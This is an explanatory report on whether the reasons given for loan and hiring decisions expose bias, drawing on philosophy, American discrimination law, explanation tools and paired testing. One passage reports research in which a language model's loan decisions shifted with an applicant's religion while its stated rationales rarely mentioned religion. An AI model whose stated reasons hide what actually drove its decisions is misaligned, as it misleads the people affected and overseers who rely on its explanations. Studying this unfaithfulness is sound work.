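# Whether explanations of decisions reveal bias, and whether machine-written reasons can be trusted to do so

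## Reasons, bias and faithfulness: the terms of the question

Courts, employers and lenders often have to give reasons for their decisions, partly because a person who knows which factors counted can spot a mistake and contest it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* makes this argument for automated decisions. Bias is one of the mistakes people hope to catch this way. Whether they can catch it depends on how the reasons were produced, which has become harder to tell now that programs make or recommend many of these decisions. Some of these programs are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write their own reasons.

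In an invented case, Nadia Karim asks her bank for a loan of $10,000. She earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,520 of it towards existing debts, a ratio of 38%. The bank refuses, and the only ground it gives in its letter is that her debts are too high for her income. That is the bank's stated reason, which means the ground a person or machine gives for a decision. Karim is Muslim, her application lists her as treasurer of a mosque, and most of her neighbours are Muslim too. She suspects that her debts had little to do with the refusal.

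### Three things called bias

Her simplest suspicion is that whoever or whatever assessed the application read the line about the mosque and marked her down for her religion. Religion, like race or sex, is a protected attribute, a trait that the law forbids decision-makers to use.

But the bank might have removed religion from its records and kept the postcode. A postcode is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a lending program trained on records that omit race but include ZIP code, which predicts repayment. Because housing is segregated, ZIP code also tracks race, and the program rejects a disproportionate number of Black borrowers, perhaps nearly as many as if it had used race directly. Philosophers disagree about whether ZIP code is a proxy in a stricter sense. On one account, an input is a proxy only if it predicts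 the outcome solely through its correlation with the protected trait. ZIP code does not qualify because it also tracks wealth and income. On another account, the history of the correlation matters, and ZIP code qualifies because past housing discrimination helped create it.

It is also possible that neither religion nor postcode played any part, and that the bank still refuses Muslims more often because they have lower incomes on average in its city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a parallel from hiring, in which an employer accepts only applicants with a high school diploma in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished school. This is usually called indirect discrimination, and it limits what any letter to Karim could reveal. If her debts were the only reason for the refusal, the letter is accurate, but the gap between the groups still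 exists, and someone has to count approvals and refusals to find it.

People also use "bias" both for an effect and for a wrong. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use it only for the effect, a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. One hiring model they tested favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which is a bias in their sense, though whether it is also unfair depends on the job. Among philosophers, Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a neutral account on which a bias is whatever steers a mind or a program towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Thomas Kelly defines bias as a fault, at least in people, and holds that a biased judge departs systematically from a genuine norm. That definition may be too broad. In *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,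 the reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always gets the same rule wrong for both teams, and who seems incompetent rather than biased.

In this report, bias means a systematic effect of some attribute on decisions. This neutral sense is more useful for discussing evidence, because an experiment alone can show that an attribute affects decisions but not that the effect is wrong. Unjustified bias means an effect of an attribute that ought not to count. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science doesn't separate the two. It defines algorithmic bias as performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", though a program could easily fit one of those descriptions without fitting the others.

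### The reason that moved the decider

Suppose a human loan officer turned Karim down because she is Muslim, and then wrote that her debts were too high. A debt ratio of 38% might be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it wasn't the officer's reason.

Philosophers call a reason that favours an action "normative" and a reason for which someone acts "motivating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might be motivated by the help it will give her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She would defend the tax with the same speech as an honest minister, so anyone who checks only whether the stated reason is a good one will approve her decision, as they would the loan officer's.

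For some purposes, checking whether the stated reasons justify the decision is the right test. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people subject to automated decisions should have a right to a justification, which needs only normative reasons. It points out that an American appeals judge reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to work out what actually drove the decision. This test is much weaker for bias, because the dispute is then about what drove the decision.

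Deciders may also be unaware of their own bias. An officer with an unconscious dislike of Muslims would not find religion among the considerations that seemed to count. Religion explains the refusal, but it is not obviously a motivating reason. To cover such cases, some philosophers ask what caused the disadvantage instead of what the decider had in mind. Their standard test is to imagine Karim's application with everything unchanged except her religion, and ask whether the bank would still refuse it. The altered application is a counterfactual, which is the same case with one or more details changed. A paired test applies this idea in practice by comparing decisions on cases that are identical except for one attribute.

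The test has two problems. If Karim's debts would have led to a refusal anyway, changing her religion would not change the decision, even if the officer acted on religion. Someone also has to choose what "everything unchanged" covers, a difficulty that *Discrimination* credits to the philosopher Lily Hu. Here, the tester would have to decide whether the non-Muslim applicant should have the same address as Karim.

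### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for software that processes language and complained that researchers kept blurring it. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge will rely on it. A reader cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the program well enough to judge its explanation would not have needed one.

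They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its intended use. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can watch the decision happen. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary across tasks and models. One such test assumes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to score models' explanations of their own behaviour. If observers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% of the time with it, the improvement, called the simulatability gain, is eight percentage points.

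(Some writers use "faithful" for text that stays true to the material a user supplied, a separate sense that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) takes care to set aside. A summary of Karim's application could get every figure right and tell her nothing about why the bank refused.)

A rationalisation is an acceptable reason that someone offers for a decision with another cause. An unfaithful explanation of this kind need not be a lie, although the word "rationalisation" suggests bad faith. *Confabulation*, an essay on the philosophy of mind, describes a member of a hiring panel who recommends Tim over Arya and cites Tim's greater confidence and experience, although Arya is just as confident and experienced. The preference came from negative associations with Arya's ethnicity and appearance, but the panel member sincerely believes the reasons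 given. Confidence and experience are usually good reasons to hire someone, which makes the bias harder to detect.

### The kinds of explanation

Karim could receive several kinds of explanation, which are produced in different ways. A person's stated reasons, such as those in an officer's letter or a judge's opinion, depend on what that person noticed and is willing to disclose.

Feature attribution scores how much each input, such as debt, income or postcode, contributed to a model's output. One common method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that gives the same result for a particular applicant, and reports its weights. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation, because a linear model that matches the original for one applicant won't match it for everyone, and the next applicant would get different weights. Another method, SHAP, uses a rule for splitting a shared bill. Suppose a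 taxi costs $10 if Alice books it and $10 more when Bob joins, but $15 if Bob books it and $5 more when Alice joins. Averaging over the two orders, Alice owes $7.50 and Bob owes $12.50. SHAP divides the model's output among its inputs in the same way.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision, such as "If your income had been 15% higher, you would have received the loan." This can be true and still leave out what Karim wants to know, because removing the line about the mosque might also have altered the decision.

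A language model can write out reasons before its answer or after it. The reasoning it writes before the answer is called a chain of thought. Because this text comes first, it can help produce the answer, so there is more reason to think it faithful than anything the model writes later. But Arcuschin and colleagues note that even when a model needs its chain of thought to do a task, the text may leave out some of what the model used. They treat the chain of thought as one more output to monitor.

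Someone can also ask a language model for its reasons after it has answered. Reasons that a model states in ordinary language are called a rationale. A rationale written at this stage cannot have caused the decision, because the model had already made it, much as the loan officer writes the letter after deciding. The rationale may or may not describe the decision well, and how often it does is an empirical question.

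### What silence about a factor shows

Karim's letter does not mention religion. How far that should reassure her is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose that 10% of lenders are biased against Muslims, and that an applicant's religion is mentioned in 1% of letters from unbiased lenders and 12% of letters from biased ones. If 1,000 lenders each write one letter, 9 of the 900 unbiased lenders mention religion and 891 do not, while 12 of the 100 biased lenders mention it and 88 do not. Of the 979 letters that don't mention religion, 88, or 9.0%, are from biased lenders. Karim's letter is one that doesn't mention it, so the probability that her lender is biased has barely changed from the 10% it was before she opened the letter.

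If biased lenders mentioned religion 80% of the time, only 20 of them would stay silent, and the probability after a silent letter would fall to 20 in 911, or 2.2%. In general, where *b* is the share of deciders who are biased, *m* the rate at which biased deciders mention the factor and *u* the rate at which unbiased ones do,

P(biased, given silence) = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *u*)].

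| Biased lenders who mention religion | Probability of bias after silence | Probability of bias after a mention |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 12% | 9.0% | 57% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 90% |

The right-hand column shows why stated reasons can be worth collecting even when the absence of any mention of religion is worthless as evidence. At the 12% rate, a letter that mentions religion raises the probability of bias from 10% to 57%, though few letters mention it.

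The 12% comes from tests by Arcuschin and colleagues. It is roughly how often the language model Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion when a sentence about religious affiliation had flipped its loan decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An unverbalized bias is a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but rarely appears in its rationales.

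An explanation helps detect bias only to the extent that biased and unbiased decision-makers explain themselves differently. If both mention religion in 12% of their letters, a letter that doesn't mention it leaves the probability of bias at 10%. Silence can even be evidence of bias. Suppose scrupulous lenders often write that religion played no part, so that 30% of unbiased letters mention it, compared with 12% of biased ones. A letter that doesn't mention religion then raises the probability of bias from 10% to 12.3%.

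Reading more letters from the same lender helps only if each letter has its own chance of mentioning religion. If that chance is 12% for a biased lender and 1% for an unbiased one, twenty letters that don't mention religion lower the probability that the lender is biased to about 1%. But if 12% of biased lenders and 1% of unbiased lenders always mention religion, and the rest never do, then after one letter that doesn't mention it, the other nineteen add no information.

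People who hold different views of reason-giving disagree about how large the gap between biased and unbiased explanations is, and how large it needs to be. Defenders of reasons hold that having to state grounds exposes bias, because a biased decider will either disclose the bad ground or struggle to find a good one. Advocates of testing hold that the gap is too small or too uncertain to rely on, and that bias should be found by varying the attribute suspected of causing it and comparing the decisions. Those who object to a double standard hold that machines need only give reasons as good as the ones people give.

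## The view that giving reasons exposes bias

Defenders of reason-giving can accept that Nadia Karim learns very little from the absence of any mention of religion. Their argument depends on her bank's claim that her debts were the reason, which she can compare with her own accounts and with the bank's treatment of other borrowers.

### Why a reason commits the person who gives it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set out the argument in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He first observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason for one ruling announces something close to a rule. Schauer writes that whoever gives a reason "is typically committed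 to that reason on future occasions".

He compares this commitment to a promise, because other people will rely on it. A court can still depart from its earlier reason, but only by naming a difference between the cases. In 1948, in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property agreements that excluded buyers by race. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. That reason would also have covered racist conditions in wills and trespass cases in which the owner's motive was racial, but the Court was unwilling to apply it to them. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled, and they could see the mismatch only because the Court had put its reason in writing.

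This argument does not require the decider to be honest. Schauer accepts that judges often reach a result first and look for legal support afterwards, and he thinks that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. Experimenters have tested sitting judges for this habit of deciding first. But a judge who invents a reason after the fact is still committed to it in the next case.

Having to give reasons may also change the decision itself. The English judge Mr Justice Sedley, quoted in *New Law Journal*, said that giving reasons may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions". A loan officer who must justify every refusal may hesitate over one she cannot defend. But Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that having to explain can make people's choices worse as well as better.

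### Four checks on a hiring decision

Suppose Joseph Mensah, who is Black, applies to manage a parcel depot. The company rejects him without an interview and writes that it wanted five years' experience managing staff, while he has three.

Mensah can check whether this is true. If he has managed staff for six years, either someone misread his CV or the company didn't check its reason carefully. He can also ask whether the reason is relevant. If the advertisement asked for two years, and most of the company's depot managers started with less than five, the requirement looks like an afterthought.

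He can then ask whether the company applied the reason to everyone. Schauer's point about generality matters most here, because a five-year requirement covers every applicant. Suppose 12 applicants fell short of five years, seven of them white and five Black, and the company interviewed four of the 12, all white. It now needs another reason for interviewing those four. Luck is one possible explanation, because a random choice of four from this group would be all white about 7% of the time. Comparing more vacancies would make luck easier to rule out. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences by the defendant's lack of remorse, but only when the defendant is Black. Each sentence looks defensible by itself, and the racism is visible only when the judge's sentences are compared.

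The last check is whether the reason has changed. If Mensah complains and the company replies that he lacked a licence to drive its vans, he can ask why the letter didn't mention one. Honest employers also add detail when someone challenges them, so an added reason is weaker evidence of bias than a reversal of the first.

Mensah can make all four checks without knowing what the manager was thinking, but he needs a specific reason to test. A vague one, such as "We appointed the strongest candidate", would pass all four. Schauer observes that courts sometimes keep their reasons narrow to preserve their freedom in later cases, and an employer with something to hide has a similar motive for being vague.

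### Pretext in American law

American employment law turns these checks into a procedure, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. After the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, he joined a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When he applied for a new opening, the company refused him and cited the protest.

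The Court set out three steps. The claimant first shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for applicants. The employer must then state a lawful reason for the rejection. Finally, the claimant may show that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. The Court suggested that Green look at whether the company had kept or rehired white workers whose acts against it were comparably serious. This comparison is the third of Mensah's checks.

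The employer does not have to prove its reason, but in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) the Court required the reason to be clear and specific enough for the claimant to answer. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker in employment, housing and jury selection.

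A false reason can help the claimant. If the company had said nothing, Mensah would have to rule out every lawful ground it might have had. Once it has given his lack of experience as its reason, he can concentrate on that. If he shows that the reason is false, the falsehood is itself evidence of bias, because an employer with a lawful reason usually has little cause to hide it.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court may infer discrimination from an employer's false reason but does not have to. The trial judge had disbelieved the employer's reasons for dismissing a Black prison officer but thought personal dislike might have been behind the dismissal. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court added that a false reason, together with the claimant's initial evidence of discrimination, can be enough for the claimant to win.

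An example with invented figures shows why the first step matters. Suppose that 10% of rejections like Mensah's are biased, and that the stated reason fails a check in 40% of biased rejections and 8% of unbiased ones. Among 1,000 rejections, 40 biased and 72 unbiased ones fail, so a failed check raises the probability of bias from 10% to 36%, which is still below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil court. If the earlier evidence had already raised the probability to 25%, the same failure would raise it to about 63%. A reason that passes the check lowers the probability only slightly, from 10% to 7%.

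### What the argument assumes

The argument has three premises. The reason must be tied to the decision, at least in that the decider has to answer for it in other cases. The reader must be able to compare those cases. And someone must be able to act on the result of the comparison.

Applicants often fail to meet the second of these conditions. Mensah knows his own work history but not the other applicants', so without a court order or a cooperative colleague he can check little beyond whether the reason is true. As for acting on the result, Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally demand explanations only when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. American judges have to explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, but jurors don't have to explain a verdict, partly because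 public scrutiny might push them towards popular but legally wrong decisions.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to act on explanations because they have a broader interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests when they deal with institutions. Before a decision, this means knowing the rules well enough to plan. Afterwards, it means being able to contest a mistake or hold someone responsible for it. If the bank gave Karim an accurate reason, she could pay off some debt and apply again, or show the bank that it had added up her debts wrongly. Because she has an interest in self-advocacy whether or not the bank is biased, Vredenburgh's argument is not evidence that explanations expose much bias, but it can support a right to explanation even where they don't.

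### Extending the argument to machines

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, think that machines can meet much the same standard as people. They say that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases turn out differently, or two different cases alike?

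A lender can answer all three without publishing its program, just as a judge can explain a sentence without describing brain activity. In some ways a program's decision is easier to examine than a person's. A company can store the program's exact inputs and run the same case again, while a manager may have forgotten or may be protecting a colleague.

But the company has to plan for this. Unless it designs the program to keep records, there may be nothing to rerun. It also needs to know in advance which factors people will ask about, because it cannot look for proxies for age in data that never recorded anyone's age. A program can reconstruct traits such as age and sex from shopping records, so it is unsafe to assume, as people often do about a manager who did not know an applicant's race, that it could not have used a trait it was never given. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want companies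 to collect protected attributes and use them only for checking.

Even if the company does all this and produces an accurate list of factors, someone still has to decide whether those factors are acceptable. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that most research on explainable AI aims to let people judge whether a decision is justified. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people usually use intuition to make that judgement from an explanation. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose workings nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, which rely on patterns that make no obvious sense. An explanation can show how a model works even when the patterns it relies on still make no obvious sense.

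Anyone would object if a hiring program marked Mensah down for belonging to a Black professional association, but most people would not know what to think if it marked him down for submitting his form after midnight. The pattern might reflect carelessness, a second job, or nothing at all. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people can judge obviously good and bad cases by intuition but not strange ones, which are also where machine learning is most valuable. For the strange cases, they recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they considered and rejected. The failure of intuition in these cases seriously limits the relevance check. It limits the check for equal treatment less, because Mensah can ask whether the program penalised everyone who applied after midnight even if he does not know why it penalised anyone.

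Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), of Tel Aviv University, make a broader criticism in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes that giving reasons serves in law: better decisions, a fair chance to challenge them, respect for people as autonomous agents, and authority for the decider. They then ask which of these purposes companies' explanation tools for ordinary users can serve.

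They think the tools fail at the first because a model, unlike a judge, does not slow down or worry about its reputation when it has to explain a decision. The tools do little for people who want to challenge a decision, because the output is an approximation that usually takes an expert to interpret. The applicant and the company also want different things, which gives the company a motive to manipulate the explanation. And it is unclear whether a machine's output can express respect for anyone. *Lost in Translation*, a longer legal article by the same three authors (2023), traces all these failures to the fact that legal reason-giving was designed for human deciders.

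The tools serve only the fourth purpose well, and this worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues most. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of the field, which found that work on explaining how systems operate had levelled off or declined while work on trust and persuasion had grown. That trend fits poorly with Zerilli's description of what the research is for.

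Their first point is right about models, but the bank that chooses the model and signs the letter is also a party to the decision, and it can lose a lawsuit. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that designers and companies may feel some of the pressure that reasons put on judges. They guess that this pressure is weak but do not measure it. Its strength probably depends on who has to defend the explanation. A company that must defend each stated reason in court has much more cause to examine its model before using it than one that only has to put an "explain" button on a website. The same question applies to the rights to an explanation in European law.

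### Explanations from a second model

Babic and Cohen dispute the premise that the reason is tied to the decision. They criticize tools such as LIME and SHAP, which derive reasons from a simpler model that imitates the original.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school where a neural network admits students by their college grades, out of 4.0, and their score on an admission test, out of 180. On a graph of grades against test scores, the network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The tool explains a decision with a straight line that runs close to the curve near that applicant. The line and the curve almost coincide for applicants with average scores but are far apart for those with a test score of 175. A student with that score who trusted the line would expect to get in with grades of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4.

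Babic and Cohen describe two applicants whose lines conflict, because neither line gives the network's result for both. If the applicants compare explanations, they will find that the school did not apply the same rule to both. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

When the parcel company applied its five-year rule to some people and not others, the inconsistency was evidence against it. Inconsistency is not evidence against the network here, because a perfectly fair network would produce the same conflict. This weakens the argument more than unfaithfulness alone would. Courts routinely handle unfaithful reasons in pretext cases, but their checks depend on honest deciders passing more often than dishonest ones.

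Babic and Cohen compare the tools to a parole judge's clerk who reviews the morning's decisions and notices that every successful prisoner had a high school equivalency diploma. The clerk then tells an unsuccessful prisoner that lacking one was the reason. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that pattern would have fitted the decisions just as well. The judge never adopted either reason, so is not committed to following it in later cases.

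They prefer a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The law school might add a hundredth of the test score to half the grade average and admit anyone whose total exceeds 3.5. Applicants could then check the rule against one another's results. But simplicity reduces accuracy. In their made-up data on 150 students, a simple model makes nine mistakes and the neural network makes six. They would not require simple models everywhere, though they tentatively favour banning opaque ones where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

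The best reply comes from the earlier paper by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who also treat the explanation as a separate system but regard its accuracy as something to measure. An auditor can take one application, make many slightly altered copies, and run each copy through both the model and its explanation:

faithfulness near this case = copies on which the two agree / copies tried.

At the imaginary law school, this test would give a high score to explanations for average applicants and expose the misleading ones at 175. A regulator could set a minimum score, or stop companies from issuing explanations that fall below it. A reason that holds only for similar applicants still covers more than one case, so Schauer's argument would apply to those applicants.

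An explanation can still get a high overall score while missing bias. Suppose an auditor makes 200 copies of Karim's application, changing her income or debts in 190 of them and her religion in ten. An explanation that leaves religion out could agree with the bank's model on all 190 and disagree on all ten. It would score 95% but be wrong about the effect of religion, which is what Karim wants to know. To catch this, the auditor has to look at the ten copies separately, and the bank's decisions on those copies are enough to show whether religion mattered, even without the explanation.

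## The view that bias is found by testing decisions, not by reading reasons

Advocates of testing think people should normally look for bias by altering applications and comparing the resulting decisions, whether or not anyone has explained those decisions. They regard discrimination as a pattern across decisions, and a refusal letter covers only one decision.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue for testing algorithms this way. A loan officer may not know what she would have decided if Karim had been Christian, or may have a motive to hide it, but a lender can run the altered application through a program and see the decision. A model whose mathematics nobody can follow may therefore be easier to check for discrimination than a person.

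They call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". A program that learns from past arrests, for instance, may carry old discrimination into its predictions of crime. In their view, the main weakness lies in the choices people make when they build a program: which outcome it predicts, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. Karim's bank might have trained its program to predict profit instead of repayment, or shown it only customers whom earlier loan officers had approved. An investigator who finds a gap between groups can ask which of these choices produced it.

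### Matched applications

Researchers tested people this way long before they tested programs, by sending employers invented applications under different names and counting the replies. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on about 5,000 CVs they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names such as Emily and Greg had to send about ten CVs to get one reply, while those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal had to send about fifteen.

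Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. They randomized the other details so that these would balance out between the groups. Employers contacted about 25% of the white-named applicants and 23% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

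The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold meant to keep false identifications to about 5% of the companies identified. They did this without asking any employer for a reason. However, they measured only first replies, and a company might treat applicants differently at the interview.

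Human decisions vary for many reasons, so by a standard calculation a researcher would need about 6,500 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap. Testing a program that always gives the same output for the same input takes far fewer. If the program refuses Karim but approves a copy of her application that differs only in religion, that pair alone shows that the change altered her result. The tester should also try a harmless edit, such as rewording the line about the mosque, because a program may react to almost any change in a borderline case.

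### Patterns that a paired test misses

Suppose the parcel company that rejected Joseph Mensah uses a program to screen applicants. The program passes 80% of those with five years' experience managing staff and 30% of the rest, whatever their race. If 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants have that experience, the program passes 650 white applicants and 500 Black applicants.

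Changing the names on these applications would not change the decisions, but counting the results would show that Black applicants passed at 77% of the white rate. American federal guidelines adopted in 1978 treated a figure below 80% as evidence of a problem.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case. American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care. Race was not among its inputs, so a tester could not vary it. The researchers instead compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were sicker. The program predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

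An accurate explanation of one patient's score would have listed items such as earlier bills and diagnoses, and few readers would have objected. This is strong evidence for testing, because the bias could not be seen in any single case.

Counting has the opposite weakness, since a gap between groups may have a good justification. American law deals with this through the doctrine of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law, even without proof of a bad motive, by using a job requirement that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. If Mensah sued, the parcel company would have to show that managing a depot takes five years' experience.

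The federal government began to withdraw from enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close those based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

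But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue. In a case against the software company Workday, a federal judge has allowed job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the law against age discrimination. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, the judge refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. By late 2026, private claimants had taken over much of the work of proving disparate impact, with fewer powers to obtain data than the government has.

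### Justified decisions, however they were made

Some philosophers defend the related view that a decision should be judged by whether it is justified, not by how the decider reached it. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that puts 100 patients in a queue for kidney transplants. White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, fill the first 50 places, and healthy Black patients in their twenties fill the rest. Tom, a Black patient in place 57, doesn't need to know how the program works to demand a justification, and it is hard to think of a good one.

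Knowing how the program works wouldn't make the queue fair either. Babic and colleagues describe an otherwise fair program that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, a rule that is unacceptable even though anyone could understand it.

They leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcomes or both. A random draw might justify an unequal distribution of scarce vaccines in an emergency, but they think it would usually be the wrong way to allocate kidneys. They also consider a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more sick Black patients than white ones.

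In this example, the hospital cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is right, so someone has to find out how the measure works on different patients. The hospital can do that without a readable account of every refusal, but it does need to know what causes the decisions.

Some defenders of this view go further and argue that a bank with good justifications for its decisions needn't reveal how its program works. They accept that someone must compare those justifications regularly, in case the bank cites a debt ceiling of 36% to refuse Karim and one of 40% to approve a Christian with the same debt ratio. They say these checks would be needed even if the bank published the program's workings, because the program could still rely on proxies.

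But suppose that no Muslim applicant last year had a ratio between 36% and 40%. The bank's records would then look consistent even if its program applied a lower ceiling to Muslims. Defenders can reply that the bank has not yet treated anyone unfairly. That may be true, but the program would reject the next Muslim applicant with a ratio of 38%, and a paired test could reveal the lower ceiling before she applied. Both groups doubt that motives can be inferred from stated reasons, but testing can find a bias that a review of justifications would miss.

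Other philosophers argue directly against a right to explanation. Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), find in both papers the complaint that such a right would demand more openness than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even good science.

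This complaint has some force against a right to a full account of every decision. It has less force against Karim's request for the main reason the bank refused her, which it could give with little effort. Moreover, judging systems by their outcomes protects people only if someone collects and examines those outcomes.

### What nobody thought to vary

A test can miss a bias if the tester varies the wrong thing. Derek Mobley, the first claimant in the Workday case, is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that his CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the claimants argue could have revealed his race. A tester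 who changed only Mobley's name would leave Morehouse on the CV and might wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

Combinations make the problem worse. A program's decision might change when two details are changed together but not when either is changed alone, and an application with 20 details that a tester could change has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Counting outcomes reveals a gap between Black and white applicants whether it comes from a name, a college or a combination of the two, but testers still have to choose which groups to compare. They can also search for new factors to vary, as Arcuschin and colleagues do by having language models propose them for tests of other language models.

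Advocates of testing can still use stated reasons as leads. If a lender's letters often mention "community commitments", a tester can investigate that phrase, even if the letters are poor evidence about any one decision.

### Who holds the program and the data

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that an investigator can run the program or see its results, but the Workday case shows how hard that can be. Employers use Workday's software to manage applications, and some switch on features that score or rank applicants. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The claimants say that such features disproportionately harm applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

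The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* first asked for data on the group membership of the people whose records Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. In a 2025 order, the District Court accepted Workday's statement that "no such data exists".

The claimants also asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers and the results of Workday's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the claimants had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The district judge then asked for reconsideration of whether Workday possessed the data, which is stored on its servers. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*,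 the answer in July was that it did not, because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. Some of the customers had told the claimants to ask Workday for the data.

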